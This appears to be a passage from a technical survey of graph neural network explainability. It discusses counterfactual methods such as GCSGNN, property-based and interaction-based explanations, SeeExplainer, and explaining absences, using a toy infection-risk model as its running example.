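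The weights are easy to interpret if there is only one layer after the similarities. With more than one, each weight in the last layer belongs to a hidden neuron that may combine several subgraphs. The similarities also measure how close two vectors are, so a high similarity does not guarantee that the graph contains the subgraph.

GCSGNN, which Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, introduced, learns a few counterfactual edits that apply to a whole class. It edits the vector $h_G$ that the network computes for a graph:

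$$\hat{h}_G = (I - MM^\top)h_G + Mg$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $M$ picks out a few entries of the vector and $g$ contains their new values. A decoder turns the edited vector back into a graph, and the network classifies that graph to check that the prediction has changed.

Editing vectors makes it easy to cover many inputs. In the infection model, replacing the hidden value $s$ with 0 reverses every high risk score, whether one neighbour is infected or three. But this edit does not identify which edges to remove, so the explanation depends on the decoder. On MUTAG, GCSGNN found counterfactuals for 99.8 per cent of the graphs it had to explain, compared with 34.5 per cent for GCFExplainer. On AIDS, the figures were 80.3 and 2.8 per cent. GCSGNN's counterfactuals were further from the originals (16.3 against 8.1 on AIDS), and coverage as measured here has no limit on that distance.

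Zheng and colleagues call GCSGNN self-explaining because its parts train together. Coverage fell most when they trained the counterfactual part afterwards, which supports joint training. However, the network predicts a graph's class from the graph's unedited vector, so the edits play no role in the prediction they explain. GCSGNN is therefore self-explaining in a weaker sense than GSAT or ProtGNN.

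### Properties, interactions and absences

The reason for a prediction is not always a subgraph, and Longa and colleagues give two examples. A customer may buy an item because it is popular, in which case the explanation is that the item's node has many edges. A street may be congested because it is the only connection between two parts of a city, in which case the explanation is its position in the whole network. The usual measure of such a position is betweenness centrality, or how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node.

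Importance scores divide such a reason among many edges. Suppose a model assigns 1 to any node with at least three edges and 0 to any other. For a node with exactly three edges, the Shapley value of each edge is 1/3. For a node with ten, it is 1/10, so each edge seems to matter less the further the node is above the threshold. A user would see ten edges with low scores, although the explanation is that the node has at least three edges.

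If a node's number of edges is an input feature, a feature mask can select it. Otherwise an explainer would need a list of candidate properties and a way to test each one, for example by swapping a node's neighbours while keeping their number constant. Model-based methods already do something similar when they describe neurons by conditions on the number of edges. Betweenness is harder because a two-layer network gives a node no information from more than two steps away, so the network must rely on a feature that records betweenness or on some local sign of it.

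Interactions are joint effects that separate scores cannot express. For two neighbours, we can measure the interaction as

$$f(\{a, b\}) - f(\{a\}) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

where $f$ is the output when only the listed neighbours are present. For the original infection model this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, because the second infected neighbour adds nothing. For $y = \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, because neither has any effect without the other. The Shapley values are 1/2 for each neighbour in both models, so this one extra number is enough to separate them. The instance-based scheme can hold scores for pairs as easily as scores for nodes, although the number of possible groups grows quickly.

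In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) first divide the graph into units to avoid scoring every group. Their example is a nitro group, whose two edges together contribute more than the sum of their separate contributions. Their method, SeeExplainer, takes the nodes with the most edges as centres, assigns the other nodes to them, and splits the resulting groups further according to how densely connected they are. It then measures the effect of removing each group and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose effect is above the average for a single edge.

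The grouping uses only the graph's structure, not the target model, so it can separate edges that the model combines. If we treat $t$ and its three neighbours as a graph, the method starts with two centres, $t$ and one of the neighbours, which are tied with each other. If that neighbour is $a$ or $b$, the two infected people end up in different groups, and the method never removes them together.

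Absences are even harder to explain, such as the lack of infected neighbours that gives a person a risk score of 0. Longa and colleagues found a similar case in their Infection dataset, where a network can recognise distant nodes much more easily by the lack of a short path from an infected node than by all the longer paths that exist. An explainer can highlight a person's healthy neighbours, as integrated gradients does with a suitable baseline, but it has nothing to highlight if the person has no contacts.

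A counterfactual that adds an edge can express the absence indirectly, by showing that the score would be 1 if this person had met someone infected. But each counterfactual covers only one possible meeting, so in a city with 1,000 infected people there are 1,000 of them, all equally small. Picking one suggests that the particular infected person in it matters. The short explanation, "no neighbour is infected", is a rule applied to a single case. A scheme that allowed instance-based explanations to be statements, as well as sets of scores, could include it.

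### Other architectures and internal mechanisms

Longa and colleagues limited their benchmark to message-passing networks on static graphs. They suggest that temporal graphs and graph transformers may need different benchmarks. They also note that evaluations typically omit models for graphs that vary in both space and time.

In a temporal graph each edge has a time, and the prediction can depend on the order of events. Suppose $a$ met $t$ on Monday and became infected on Wednesday. The edge exists and $a$ is infected, but that meeting could not have infected $t$. An explainer therefore has to score events instead of edges, which is a modest extension of the scheme. The temporal version of layer-wise relevance propagation described earlier shows that an existing family can be extended this way. Kakkad and colleagues nevertheless treat temporal explainers as a separate category.

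Graph transformers use attention, and in many designs every node can receive information from every other node, whether or not an edge connects them. A node's computation graph is then the entire input, even with a single layer. An edge mask would miss any influence that passes between unconnected nodes, so an explainer would need scores for pairs of nodes or for the nodes themselves.

Explaining a network's internal mechanism means describing the steps by which it computes its output. Matching neurons to concepts is part of this. An explanation of the mechanism should differ between the two forms of the infection model, unlike an explanation of what the score depends on, because $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ detects that nobody is infected, while $s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ counts infections and subtracts any beyond the first.
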